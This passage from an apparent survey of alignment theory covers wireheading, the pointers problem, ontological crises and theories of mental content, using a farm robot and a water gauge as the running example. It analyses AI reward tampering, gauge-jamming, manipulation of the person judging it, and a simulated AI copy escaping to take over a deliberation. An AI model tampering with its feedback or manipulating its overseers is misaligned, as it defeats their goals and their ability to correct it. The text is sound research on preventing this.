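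The *very hard problem* assumes that no precaution can rule out manipulation. An agent with time travel, for example, could change the person before the moment at which the designers fixed the standard. In Demski's other example, an AI's goal is to do whatever an imaginary society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The AI works out that this society would simulate the real world to understand what it was deciding about, and that the simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could break out of the simulation, it could take over the deliberation and make the society's values as easy as possible to satisfy. Because the AI and its copy reason identically, the copy will follow this plan if the AI adopts it. Fixing a date would not prevent this, because the society exists only as a thought experiment.

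Demski uses these scenarios to ask whether there is a principled sense in which an agent can serve a standard it can manipulate, without claiming that anyone should worry about the scenarios themselves. The best proposal he has seen, which he tentatively credits to Stuart Armstrong, is to delete the manipulative causal paths from the agent's model before it decides. This can produce senseless plans. For example, suppose an agent must not manipulate Sally, who is in a room with Ben. Both hear the same words and are equally easy to influence. With the path to Sally deleted, the agent plans as if its words will persuade Ben but not Sally, although in fact the two will react alike.

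### Taking the feedback too literally

In the discussion under the post, Demski treats wireheading as one example of a very general failure, which is to identify the process that generates feedback too literally with the truth or value the feedback was meant to teach. In the easy problem, high reward becomes the definition of success, though the designers meant it only as evidence. In the hard problem, the definition becomes the person's eventual satisfaction, and in the very hard problem, the verdict of an ideal society. Each signal is better than the one before it, but all of them can still differ from what the designers wanted.

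Demski suggests that the system treat all feedback as a proxy. Designers could also give feedback on how the system reasons, for example by telling the robot that a plan to persuade the farmer rests on a misreading of its goal. But the system could take this feedback too literally as well, perhaps by learning which reasoning its designers like to see. Demski thinks an earlier proposal along these lines was not enough to make the idea work. The practical lesson he draws from the diagnosis is to test any proposed training scheme by looking for its own version of wireheading.

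### Cleaning a sensor, persuading a judge, taking a painkiller

Many harmless actions affect an agent's input. A robot, for example, changes its camera's view of the room every time it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering with the input only if it falls outside the range the designer intended, so cleaning a dirty sensor normally does not count.

A robot's choice of repairs can still reveal that its goal is about the reading. Suppose the tank's gauge has two faults. Dirt makes it miss 5% of full tanks, and a loose wire makes it read "full" for 5% of tanks that are not. Removing the dirt raises the probability of a "full" reading after pumping from 0.86 to 0.905, so both robots have a reason to do it. Fixing the wire as well lowers that probability to 0.90, so only the robot that wants a full tank has a reason to do it. The robot that wants a "full" reading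 makes the gauge more accurate by removing the dirt, so only its failure to fix the wire reveals its goal.

Correcting a judge's mistake about the facts is like cleaning a gauge. If the farmer wrongly thinks the tank is empty, the robot can lift the lid and show him the water. Arguments about what he should want are harder to classify. Suppose the robot argues, soundly, that a half-full tank would be enough for the crops. If the farmer wanted a full tank only for the crops' sake, the robot has corrected a poor signal of what they need. But if the robot's goal refers to the farmer's wishes themselves, it has changed the thing it was supposed to serve, however good the argument was. Demski admits that he isn't sure how to tell manipulative influences from the rest. One partial test is whether the robot would have offered an equally good argument that made its own work harder, since a robot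 with many sound arguments to choose from could mislead the farmer by selecting the convenient ones. Wanting accurate feedback doesn't make an agent safe either. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent eager to learn a user's true preferences might interrogate the user by force.

People take painkillers to change a signal, since pain often reports damage to the body. A runner who numbs a sprained ankle and keeps running reduces the pain while harming the ankle. If she wanted a sound ankle, this fits the definition of wireheading. But pain is also unpleasant in itself. A patient whose broken leg is already in plaster learns nothing more from the pain and may just want it to stop. That goal refers to the feeling itself, so the pill achieves it. The runner may also want both less pain and a sound ankle, in which case she can take the pill and rest. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* classifies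 such cases by where they act, so virtual reality counts as tampering with inputs and drugs that mimic dopamine count as tampering with the reward signal. This classification doesn't distinguish a drug taken by mistake from one taken for good reason.

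## Values defined inside one model of the world: the pointers problem

A farmer who wants a full tank can lift the lid and show the robot what he means. *The Pointers Problem* deals with goals that nobody can show in this way, because they are defined within a person's own model of the world. A helper with a different model, even a more accurate one, may find nothing in it that matches what the person wants.

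### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner. The person has a world-model in which arrows run from causes to effects, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A* = *a*)]

Here *X* stands for all the variables in the model and *u* is the person's utility function. The term do(*A* = *a*) means that the person sets the action, so the model counts what the action causes and ignores what the action might reveal about its own causes. Real people aren't this tidy. But if the problem arises even for an ideal reasoner, correcting people's biases will not remove it. The argument then has five steps:

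1. Most variables in the model are latent. Light reaches the eye, and the person infers trees, cars and other people from it. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.
2. Utility depends mostly on these latent variables. People care about other people, and hardly at all about patterns of light on the retina.
3. Utility depends on the variables' true values and not on anyone's estimates of them. Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't get what they want from a grimace that looks like a smile.
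4. The variables belong to the person's model. They may match nothing in the physical world and nothing in another agent's model.
5. A helper that tries to raise the true value of *u* may therefore have nothing definite to raise.

Steps 3 and 4 are hard to reconcile. If people care about how things actually are, the inputs to *u* should be things in the world. But the inputs can't be the complete physical state of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

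The pointers problem is to identify which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do. A solution must also define "correspond" precisely enough for designers to build it into an AI's objective. Suppose the robot's model tracks every water molecule in the tank but has no variable for the water level. The height of the water's surface is still a function of the molecules' positions, so the farmer's variable has a match. "Tree" probably has one too. An observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model would have a reason to notice the pattern. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably have no match.

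A helper can use the person's model, in which *u* makes sense, but then it makes all of that model's false predictions. Or it can use its own better model, but the variables *u* takes as inputs may not exist there. Wentworth compares learning someone's values without their variables to imitating a text-search program when you have no text to search.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects in a comment on Demski's follow-up post that people don't have utility functions, and that asking what someone wants "in terms of a utility function" is slightly misdirected. He would rather ask how to train an AI whose thinking reliably develops into caring about people, in whatever form that takes in the AI's own *ontology*, the kinds of things its world-model contains. He is probably right about utility functions, but the argument depends on them less than it seems to. A person with loose, conflicting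 wishes still has wishes about things like a friend's happiness, and a helper still needs to know what those wishes are about. Turner's question also leaves open what would count as caring about people in an unfamiliar ontology.

### Ranking pictures and ranking actions

Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The AI hasn't yet learned that the genocide matters, so it doesn't draw attention to it, and the person ranks that world the same as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. When a picture does show a mass grave, usually in a news broadcast, the person ranks that world low. The AI concludes that people dislike news coverage of mass graves, so it will suppress the coverage if that is easier than preventing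 the killing.

The AI has learned to raise the person's estimate of *u* instead of *u* itself. Lang and colleagues found the same failure when evaluators see only part of what an assistant does. The example also assumes that "genocide" refers to something in the world, since otherwise the person's estimate could not be wrong. It leaves open how to specify what the person is estimating.

The usual remedy for wireheading suggests a change of method. The AI could describe the actions available to it and ask the person to rank those. In symbols, it would maximise

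E[*u*(*X*) | do(*X*_AI = *x*)]

where *x* is the AI's action and the expectation uses the person's model, the only place where *u* is sure to make sense. This would work for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, an accurate model and a clear idea of where the AI's actions fit in it. Real people fall short on every count:

- They can't work out all the consequences of what a capable AI might do.
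- Their models may give wrong predictions even when they do the working out.
- Some actions have no place in their models. A medieval farmer asked to rank a plan for genetically engineering his wheat would have no variable to put it in.

More data alone would not solve the problem of accuracy. People normally judge a model by how well it predicts what they observe, but here the model needs to estimate latent variables well. If a latent variable corresponds to nothing in the world, it has no correct value to estimate.

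### Five problems under one name

Demski's *The Pointers Problem* separates the different things that readers took Wentworth's post to be about. He treats Goodhart's law as the background to all of them. A measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it, so a roughly correct account of what people value isn't good enough.

| Problem | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | What would people prefer if they could properly evaluate their options? | The farmer can't compare two irrigation plans that run to a thousand pages |
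| Compressed pointers | How can a short instruction direct a system to values that nobody has written out? | "Help the farmer get what he wants" |
| Identifiability | Which values does a person's behaviour reveal? | The farmer fills his tank every evening, for reasons unknown |
| Ontology mismatch | What does a goal stated in one model mean in another? | The farmer wants "healthy soil", and the robot's model contains only chemicals and microbes |
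| Manipulation | How can a system serve values that it can change? | The robot persuades the farmer to want less water |

Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about amplification. He calls the manipulation problem the hard problem of wireheading.

The amplification problem would remain even if an AI had a perfect model of a person's judgment. The AI could search for the option the person would rate highest and might find one that looks wonderful only because the person can inspect just a small part of it. Researchers have proposed several standards that go beyond unaided judgment. One is the verdict people would reach after an ideal debate between AIs. Another is what people would want if they knew more, were somewhat smarter and had "grown up longer together". Demski wants any such proposal to include both an abstract definition of the improved judgment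 and a practical way to obtain it. Wentworth replies that people only need to compare actions, so amplification would have to help them compare actions that differ in more complicated ways, but would not have to give them a precise score for everything.

A system can have the goal of cooperating with people before it knows much about them, just as a new assistant can set out to help an employer whose tastes they have yet to learn. A compressed pointer relies on this, and the goal may be far simpler than the values it refers to. The usual plan is to infer those values from what people do, which raises the problem of identifiability.

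### What behaviour leaves open

Even an ideal maximiser's choices reveal little about its values, and nothing about how much it values people it can't affect. Theorems in decision theory show how to recover a utility function from choices, but they require far more choices than anyone makes. Demski's example is a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which assumes that the agent can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Just ten states and ten outcomes give ten billion such assignments, many of them absurd, such as an action that floods the fields in a drought and parches them if it rains.

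People also make mistakes, which adds a further difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. If π is the behaviour, then *p*(*R*) = π. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation can't recover *R*, because a planner that ignores its input and always produces π fits any reward function. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. If −*p* is a planner that reverses the sign of the reward it receives and then plans as *p* would, the pair (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same behaviour as (*p*, *R*) and takes hardly any longer to describe. The farmer who fills his tank may want it full and be fairly good at getting what he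 wants, or want it empty and be fairly good at getting the opposite. Some useless explanations are also close to the simplest possible, including one in which the farmer wants only to do exactly what he does.

The proofs assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is more complicated than the useless ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A correct account of a person would have to state, for example, exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate and for wine, and people disagree about which choices are rational. The reversed-sign result doesn't depend on this argument, since it requires only that the correct and reversed explanations be equally simple.

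People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people could not have learned these from observation alone. Turner doubts that people are born with this knowledge, and thinks it more likely that the learning process favours certain explanations of other people's behaviour. Wherever these assumptions come from, an AI that learns from behaviour needs something that makes "he wants it full" more plausible than "he wants it empty and keeps failing".

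### A helper that has no concept of depression

An AI that has the right assumptions and correctly infers what a person wants may still be unable to act on the answer, because the answer is in the person's terms. Demski illustrates this with depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Many psychologists think there is no such condition, only symptoms that reinforce one another.

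A mind has reason to posit the hidden cause anyway, because it simplifies the model. A model that links each of five symptoms directly to every other needs ten links, while a model with one hidden cause needs five. For twenty symptoms the numbers are 190 and 20. Demski suggests that minds posit latent variables when doing so fits the data at least as well, shortens the description and keeps the model fast enough to run. A variable can meet these conditions without existing. But someone who takes the model literally believes in a fact beyond the symptoms, and may come to care about it.

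Now imagine that people can't grasp the more detailed picture and want to get rid of depression, while their AI understands every link between the symptoms and has no variable for depression. The AI ought to be *better* at helping than something with the human model. Demski goes through what it might try:

- It could convince people that they have cured depression. This raises their estimate of a variable that the AI can't find, and it is plainly a failure.
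- It could adopt the human model, but then it throws away the knowledge that made it useful.
- It could look for the most faithful translation between the two models and serve the translated goal, which is how Demski understands Wentworth's approach. But there may be no good translation, and an AI that always uses the best one available would carry on regardless.

Demski's own proposal starts from the person's point of view. People can believe that someone else tracks a thing they care about better than they do. He imagines talking to a psychiatrist, also trained in philosophy and research psychology, who has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are more than their own.

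Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be depressed or not before considering any evidence. She believes that her own judgment is right 75% of the time, that the psychiatrist's is right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the probability that the psychiatrist is right is

(0.95 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75) = 0.2375 / 0.275 ≈ 0.86

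She does the calculation entirely within her own model, which treats depression as a real hidden condition. By that calculation, she should still defer to someone whose theory may not treat it as one.

Demski therefore suggests that an AI should pursue people's values using models that people believe track what they care about well. The AI's estimate has to correlate with the true value of the variable, as people understand that variable. Correlating with people's own estimates would not be enough, since an AI could achieve that by fooling them. In his reply, Wentworth says he had reached a similar view and thinks any solution must use this approach at some level.

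The proposal can fail safely, because the AI isn't permitted to act on a model unless people believe that the model tracks what they care about. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on people's beliefs about the AI, which may be wrong and which the AI may be able to influence. Demski assumes that people can inspect the AI's design, if not everything it has learned, and judge whether it is trying to fool them. He also notes that people could approve of what an AI does without being sure that it tracks any particular variable, if they expect its actions to turn out well. Approval would then depend less on the AI's model and more on people's ability to foresee consequences.

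### Ghosts

Wentworth's most puzzling example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, and wouldn't settle for just believing that they are. It isn't clear what someone helping this person should do if there are no ghosts.

One answer is that it should do nothing, since nobody is there to be unhappy. Demski thinks this misses Wentworth's point, so he changes the example to a community whose members try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who explain honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. In that case, learning that there are no ghosts would matter a great deal.

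A helper that understands the members' beliefs could still work out what they would go on to value, if those beliefs already settle how they would react to the news. Demski therefore adds the condition that they would not trust their own reaction. They might keep their values and drop the explanations. They might discard everything the ghosts had justified and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which of their values they would have held anyway. The community needs help thinking this through, because a helper that simply predicted the most likely reaction would treat a moment of confusion as a considered judgment.

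Turner objects that this is contrived. He thinks of a person's values as many separate influences on their decisions, only a few of which involve ghosts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts loses those few, but the rest still lead them to protect their family much as before. A mind could conceivably depend almost entirely on a single concept that it later has to abandon, but he doesn't find this possibility very worrying.

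This seems right about a person who loses one belief. People give up religions and scientific theories without losing interest in their children. The point is less reassuring when a helper's model differs from the person's throughout. On Wentworth's account, trees, cars and other people are latent variables, as ghosts are, and such a helper might lack a match for many of them at once. The problem is more serious if few human concepts pick out patterns that any good model would contain. Wentworth expects that many do, and he tries to identify which ones in his later work on natural latents.

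People may also be unsure what purpose their own concept served. A comment under Demski's post points out that someone who burns incense for the ghosts may also do it partly to fit in and because they like incense. If the ghosts turn out not to exist, a helper should keep buying incense if the person likes it, but should first find out what the neighbours are doing if the person burned it to fit in.

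### When an agent replaces its own model

The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent. Peter de Blanc described it nine years before Wentworth's post, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent that learns a better ontology than the one its programmers used to define its utility function. In his example, the agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as it used to conceive of them, leaving it unable to use its goal to decide what to do. He calls this an *ontological crisis*.

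An agent whose goal concerns only its sensory inputs does not have this problem, because those inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because it gives the agent a reason to manipulate its inputs.

His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the hidden state changes probabilistically, and the new state produces an observation. To carry utilities from an old model O₀ to a new model O₁, he looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a state in O₁ is then the average of the utilities in O₀, weighted by the probabilities φ gives for that state.

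To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. For example, if the agent translates its present state from O₁ into O₀, applies an action there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what O₁ predicts directly. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps that minimize the sum of the mismatches in both directions.

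He tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns there are five. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the search, with the resulting utilities. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

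| New square | Matching old squares | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as it should. The other goal survives too, though the new middle square counts as half a success. Whether it should is hard to say, because in the old model the second square from the left was also the one two steps from the right end. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back recovers most of the original information. This is true starting from the old model, but starting from the new one, the middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

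The right end is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. The method does worse with goals about things the agent can't observe. Suppose both models say that a missing friend is either happy or unhappy, that this never changes, and that it doesn't affect anything the agent sees. A map that matches "happy" with "unhappy" then scores as well as one that matches "happy" with "happy", because the method deliberately ignores how the states are labelled. After adopting the new model, the agent could want its friend to be unhappy. A link between happiness and something else in the model, such as the friend's earlier health, could break the tie.

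De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same set of actions.

### Whether the problem is new

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, reviewed Wentworth's post and called his question important but "not that novel". She considers it very similar to de Blanc's. De Blanc writes about one agent changing its model and uses hidden states, while Wentworth writes about a user and an AI with different models and uses causal networks.

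She is right that the two share the mathematical problem of carrying a utility function from one model to another, but they differ in practice. De Blanc's agent has explicit descriptions of both models. Nobody has such a description of a person's world-model, so an AI would have to infer the model and the values together, which brings back the problem of identifiability. De Blanc's agent has also given up its old model, whereas the person still believes theirs and may not accept the AI's.

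Kosoy's review also suggests an approach to this problem. Because people learn, it treats a person as having many hypotheses about the world rather than one fixed model. Kosoy starts with a rough model that contains the things the person cares about and leaves most of the details open. Each hypothesis the person could come to believe includes a map ι from its detailed states to the states of the rough model. If *r* gives the value of each rough state, the value of a detailed state *s* is *r*(ι(*s*)). De Blanc's agent has to find a translation after its model changes, but here each hypothesis already includes one, so learning never leaves the person without values.

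The drawback is that the rough model can never change. Someone whose rough model contains ghosts must keep interpreting the world as containing ghosts, whatever they learn. The approach therefore works best when the rough model is vague enough to fit many possible worlds. Kosoy also leaves open what such an agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but disagree about what matters.

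Like Demski, she wants an AI to adopt the person's starting beliefs as well as their values, so that using the AI makes sense from the person's own point of view. She argues that the AI could still do better than the person because it can observe and do different things, including running computations that the person can't.

### Knowing what someone means without caring about it

A solution to the pointers problem would identify what a person's goal refers to, but it would not make an agent pursue that goal. The robot whose goal is a "full" reading already has a good variable for the water level. Teaching it more about what the farmer means by "full" would, if anything, help it predict when he might become suspicious.

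Language models usually understand what people ask for. This is good evidence that many human concepts have some match inside a trained network, and it makes Wentworth's dilemma less severe for everyday requests. But designers would still need to find the match and build an objective or a training signal around it, and the trained system would then have to adopt that objective rather than another that earns the same reward.

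Wentworth called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values. Demski considers it mostly a problem of specifying the right objective, and treats getting a system to adopt that objective as a largely separate problem. In his view, a designer could solve the pointers problem completely and still train a robot that jams the gauge.

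## What makes a goal about one thing rather than another

The two robots in the tank example want different things because the example gave them different utility functions, but a trained robot doesn't come with a stated utility function. Suppose a farmer trains a robot for a year with the gauge behind a locked panel, nobody ever interferes with it, and the robot learns to pump whenever the tank is low. The training leaves only a set of numbers inside the robot. Something has to make it true that those numbers amount to wanting a full tank, wanting a "full" reading, or wanting either.

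In philosophy, the *content* of a thought, belief or desire is what it is about. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have tried to explain content in terms of causes, history or behaviour, without assuming that anything already has meaning. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should. Thoughts can't get their content by agreement, because people need thoughts to agree on anything.

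To apply the theories, suppose training has given the robot an internal state *F* that turns on when its camera shows a "full" reading, and the robot pumps until *F* is on. The robot seems to be trying to fill a tank if *F* is about the water, but to get a "full" reading if *F* is about the gauge.

### Why causes and correlations are not enough

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe used this example in 1977 to suggest that causes determine what a representation is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories of this kind, which hold that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them.

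In its simplest form, the causal theory leaves no room for mistakes. Someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Because paper caused the thought, the simple theory makes the thought about cats or crumpled paper, so the person was right. Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem* in 1984. A causal theory has to explain why a thought means "cat" and not "cat or anything else that ever sets it off". For the robot, the simple theory makes *F* about a full tank or a jammed gauge or a fault in the camera, so a robot that stands idle because a vandal jammed the gauge would have no false belief.

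One repair counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a working gauge. This excludes the vandal but doesn't distinguish the level from the reading, because both cause *F* under normal conditions.

Fred Dretske's theory uses information instead of causes. On his strict definition, a state *indicates* something only if, under the background conditions, the state gives that thing a probability of 1. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his example of a doorbell, which indicates that someone is at the door until people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them. By this standard, *F* indicates a "full" reading, because it never comes on without one as long as the camera works. It does not indicate a full tank, since a "full" reading after pumping makes a full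 tank only 99.4% likely. A defender could add "the gauge makes no errors" to the background conditions, but would need a reason for choosing that condition that doesn't assume *F* is about the tank.

Dretske accepted that indicating differs from representing, since a state that indicates something can't be wrong about it. He proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. A stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating the fuel level, so it can misrepresent the level. The theory then needs an account of functions.

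### The distality problem

The disjunction problem concerns different things that can set off the same state, such as cats and paper. The *distality problem* arises even when nothing goes wrong. When a full tank switches on the robot's *F*, the causes run in a line:

water level → gauge reading → camera image → *F*

Every link in the chain occurs whenever *F* is correctly on, so a theory of content has to explain why *F* is about the water, the most distant link, rather than the reading or the image. The same question arises for human perception. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object rather than the pattern of light on their retinas, since otherwise they would not walk over and sit down.

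Better correlation can't explain why *F* is about the level rather than the reading. In a causal chain where each link affects later ones only through its neighbour, *F* cannot carry more information about the level than about the reading, by a basic result in information theory. A theory that picks the best-correlated cause will therefore never favour the distant one. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche (2019), working with Elliott Sober, examined 8 theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both.

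Dretske's own example, in "Misrepresentation" (1986), is a bacterium that lives in the ocean and dies in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside it line up with magnetic north and so lead it down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacterium, like the vandal in the robot example, can mislead it, in this case up to its death. If the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly and the bacterium was unlucky, even though this looks like an error about where the oxygen is.

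Dretske's solution was to require learning. A creature with one way of detecting a thing may represent only the nearer cause. Adding a second way doesn't help, since the state could be about "magnetic north or dim light". But if the creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing without limit, no fixed list of nearer causes covers everything that triggers the state. The distant thing is what the signs have in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a finite list. Dretske could appeal to signs the creature might have learned, though Loewer doubted this would succeed. The proposal also seems to imply that no sense that works from birth can represent distant things.

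A robot with a single gauge fails Dretske's test, but one that learned to switch *F* on at the sound of the overflow pipe, and later at the weight of the tank, would do much better.

Fodor proposed that a state is about the cause on which its other causes depend, a relation he called *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes sometimes cause thoughts of dogs, but only because dogs do. On this account, the thought is about dogs because foxes would stop causing it if dogs did, but dogs would still cause it if people learned to recognise foxes.

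This theory has trouble with the tank. If someone cuts the float inside the gauge, full tanks stop causing *F*, but "full" readings still cause it. If the robot can't see the reading, full tanks stop causing *F* as well. The link from the tank to *F* therefore depends on the link from the reading to *F*, but not the reverse, so the theory implies that *F* is about the reading. Fodor discussed the corresponding problem for a dog seen through a single pattern on the retina. If many patterns can set off the thought of a dog, dogs still cause it when any one pattern is cut off, so no single pattern is fundamental. But the dog isn't fundamental either, because the old patterns would still set off the thought if dogs came to look and sound different. The theory then seems to give the thought no content at all.

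Peter Schulte's more recent proposal relies on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to see an object as having a stable size or colour while the image on the retina changes. On his view, a state has distant content only if a mechanism of this kind produces it. The robot might qualify if it corrected the gauge for temperature, so that *F* came on at several needle positions that all meant a full tank. Garson raises three objections in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* One is that the core of the proposal is a restricted version of Dretske's appeal to many routes.

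### The frog, the fly and the red flag

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive. According to the most popular theory of biological functions, that is why pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that use functions like these to explain content. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and in the same way a state can have the function of matching something that isn't there, which makes error possible.

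The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two leading accounts of what the signal in the frog's brain is about.

Ruth Millikan argues that what a signal means depends on the systems that use it. The frog's tongue mechanism survived because it fed the frog, which it could do only when the signal coincided with food, so the signal means "frog food here". This gives Millikan an answer to the distality problem, which is why the signal is about food rather than the light on the frog's retina: the light alone doesn't feed the frog. She treats the bacterium in the same way. The machinery that acts on the direction of its magnets works properly only if it leads the bacterium towards less oxygen, so the signal is about where there is less oxygen and not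 about where north is.

Critics reply that the frog also needed the food to be free of infection and no crow to be nearby, and that nobody would count these conditions as part of what the frog's signal means. Millikan answers that the signal could have such a specific meaning only if the frog's eye were sensitive to signs of infection and crows.

Karen Neander looks at the system that *produces* the signal. A visual system can be selected only for responding to things it does respond to, and a frog's doesn't respond to nutritional value, so the signal means "something small, dark and moving". The frog's visual system also responds to patterns of light on the retina, so Neander adds a condition about means and ends to rule these out as the content. Evolution favoured frogs that responded to the light because this was a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, not the other way round.

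The two accounts give different answers in a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski that closely resembles the jammed gauge. The *kimu* are imaginary creatures with a mutation that lets them see red. They like red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. Predators called *snorf* hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state when they see red means "no snorf here", while on Neander's it means "red". The kimu would walk eagerly into a pack of snorf if there were a red flag among them.

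Pietroski takes the flag to show that the kimu want red. Millikan accepts that her theory implies otherwise, but points out that if mental states could only be about their visible causes, they could never be about something invisible, such as whether a plant is nutritious. Both sides agree about what the kimu will do. For predicting their behaviour around a red flag, "they want to see red" is the more useful description, even if avoiding snorf explains why there are kimu who like red.

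For the robot, Millikan's and Neander's theories both depend on what did the selecting. Millikan's requires knowing what the pump controller, which uses *F*, is supposed to achieve, and Neander's requires knowing whether training favoured responding to the level or only to the reading.

### Desires need their own account

Causal and informational theories were built for perception and belief, which are supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is supposed to change it. The farmer's desire for a full tank is often strongest when the tank is empty, so full tanks can't cause the desire, and the desire carries no information that a full tank exists. These theories may explain the robot's *F*, but they don't explain why the robot is trying to switch *F* on.

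In David Papineau's account, the content of beliefs depends on the content of desires. A desire's content is the effect for which natural selection or the individual's own learning favoured it in the past. A belief's content is the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the desires it serves. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief they are acting on is that there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which the trip would get them food.

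Some desires have no history of success, either because they are new, like the first desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, or because they never bring about what is desired, like the desire for sunny weather. Papineau can reply that people build new desires out of concepts that acquired their content in older desires, although the details still need to be worked out.

The deeper problem is that a successful desire has many effects. A desire for food leads to movement, then eating, then the uptake of nutrients, then better chances of having offspring, and selection favoured all of them. The robot's desire has a similar series of effects: the pump turns, the level rises, the gauge reads "full", reward arrives and the robot's settings change. Papineau's later answer is that the content is only the most immediate effect at the level where the desire counts as a single part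 of the system. This plausibly rules out the reward and the change in settings. The content might then be the full tank, but it might also be the turning of the pump. Critics dispute whether Papineau's answer identifies the content even of a desire for food.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder distinguishes three things that go with wanting something: being moved to get it, being pleased when it happens, and learning from it as a reward. He argues that only the third makes something a desire. On his view, to want a thing for its own sake is to have a representation of it that helps drive the system's learning signal, so someone who can't act and feels no pleasure could still have desires.

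On Schroeder's theory, what the robot wants depends on what the gauge's output represents, because that output drives learning. The robot wants a full tank if the output represents the level, but a reading if it represents only the position of a needle. The distality problem therefore returns, because the theory needs another account of what the output represents. The theory's verdict also depends on what counts as part of the robot. If the reward program runs on a computer in the barn, it isn't obvious that the robot itself has a representation that drives learning. And if the farmer switches learning off after a year, the robot then has no desires in Schroeder's sense, although it goes on pumping every evening.

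### What training selected for

Training resembles selection, since it keeps and strengthens what earned reward. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this idea to language models, using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's list of three processes that can determine what counts as success for a system: natural selection, contributing to the system's own survival, and learning from feedback. A trained robot plainly has a history of learning from feedback, but it is harder to say what that history selected for.

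For every thousand times the robot pumped during training, the tank's level and the gauge's reading disagreed about 50 times. In 45 of these cases the tank was full but the gauge didn't show it, and in 5 the gauge read "full" when the tank wasn't. The reward always followed the reading.

A perfect gauge would remove those 50 cases, but the difficulty would remain because the tank's level would still affect the robot's settings only through the reading. Food matters to a frog's survival whatever the frog sees. A frog fed by hand in the dark does well, while one that watches a film of flies starves. By contrast, a full tank reinforces nothing in the robot if the gauge is dead, and a gauge jammed at "full" reinforces whatever the robot just did, even when the tank is empty. So the argument that the frog's signal is about something distant, the food, seems to imply that the robot's state is about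 something near, the reading, because the pump controller was reinforced when *F* coincided with "full" readings.

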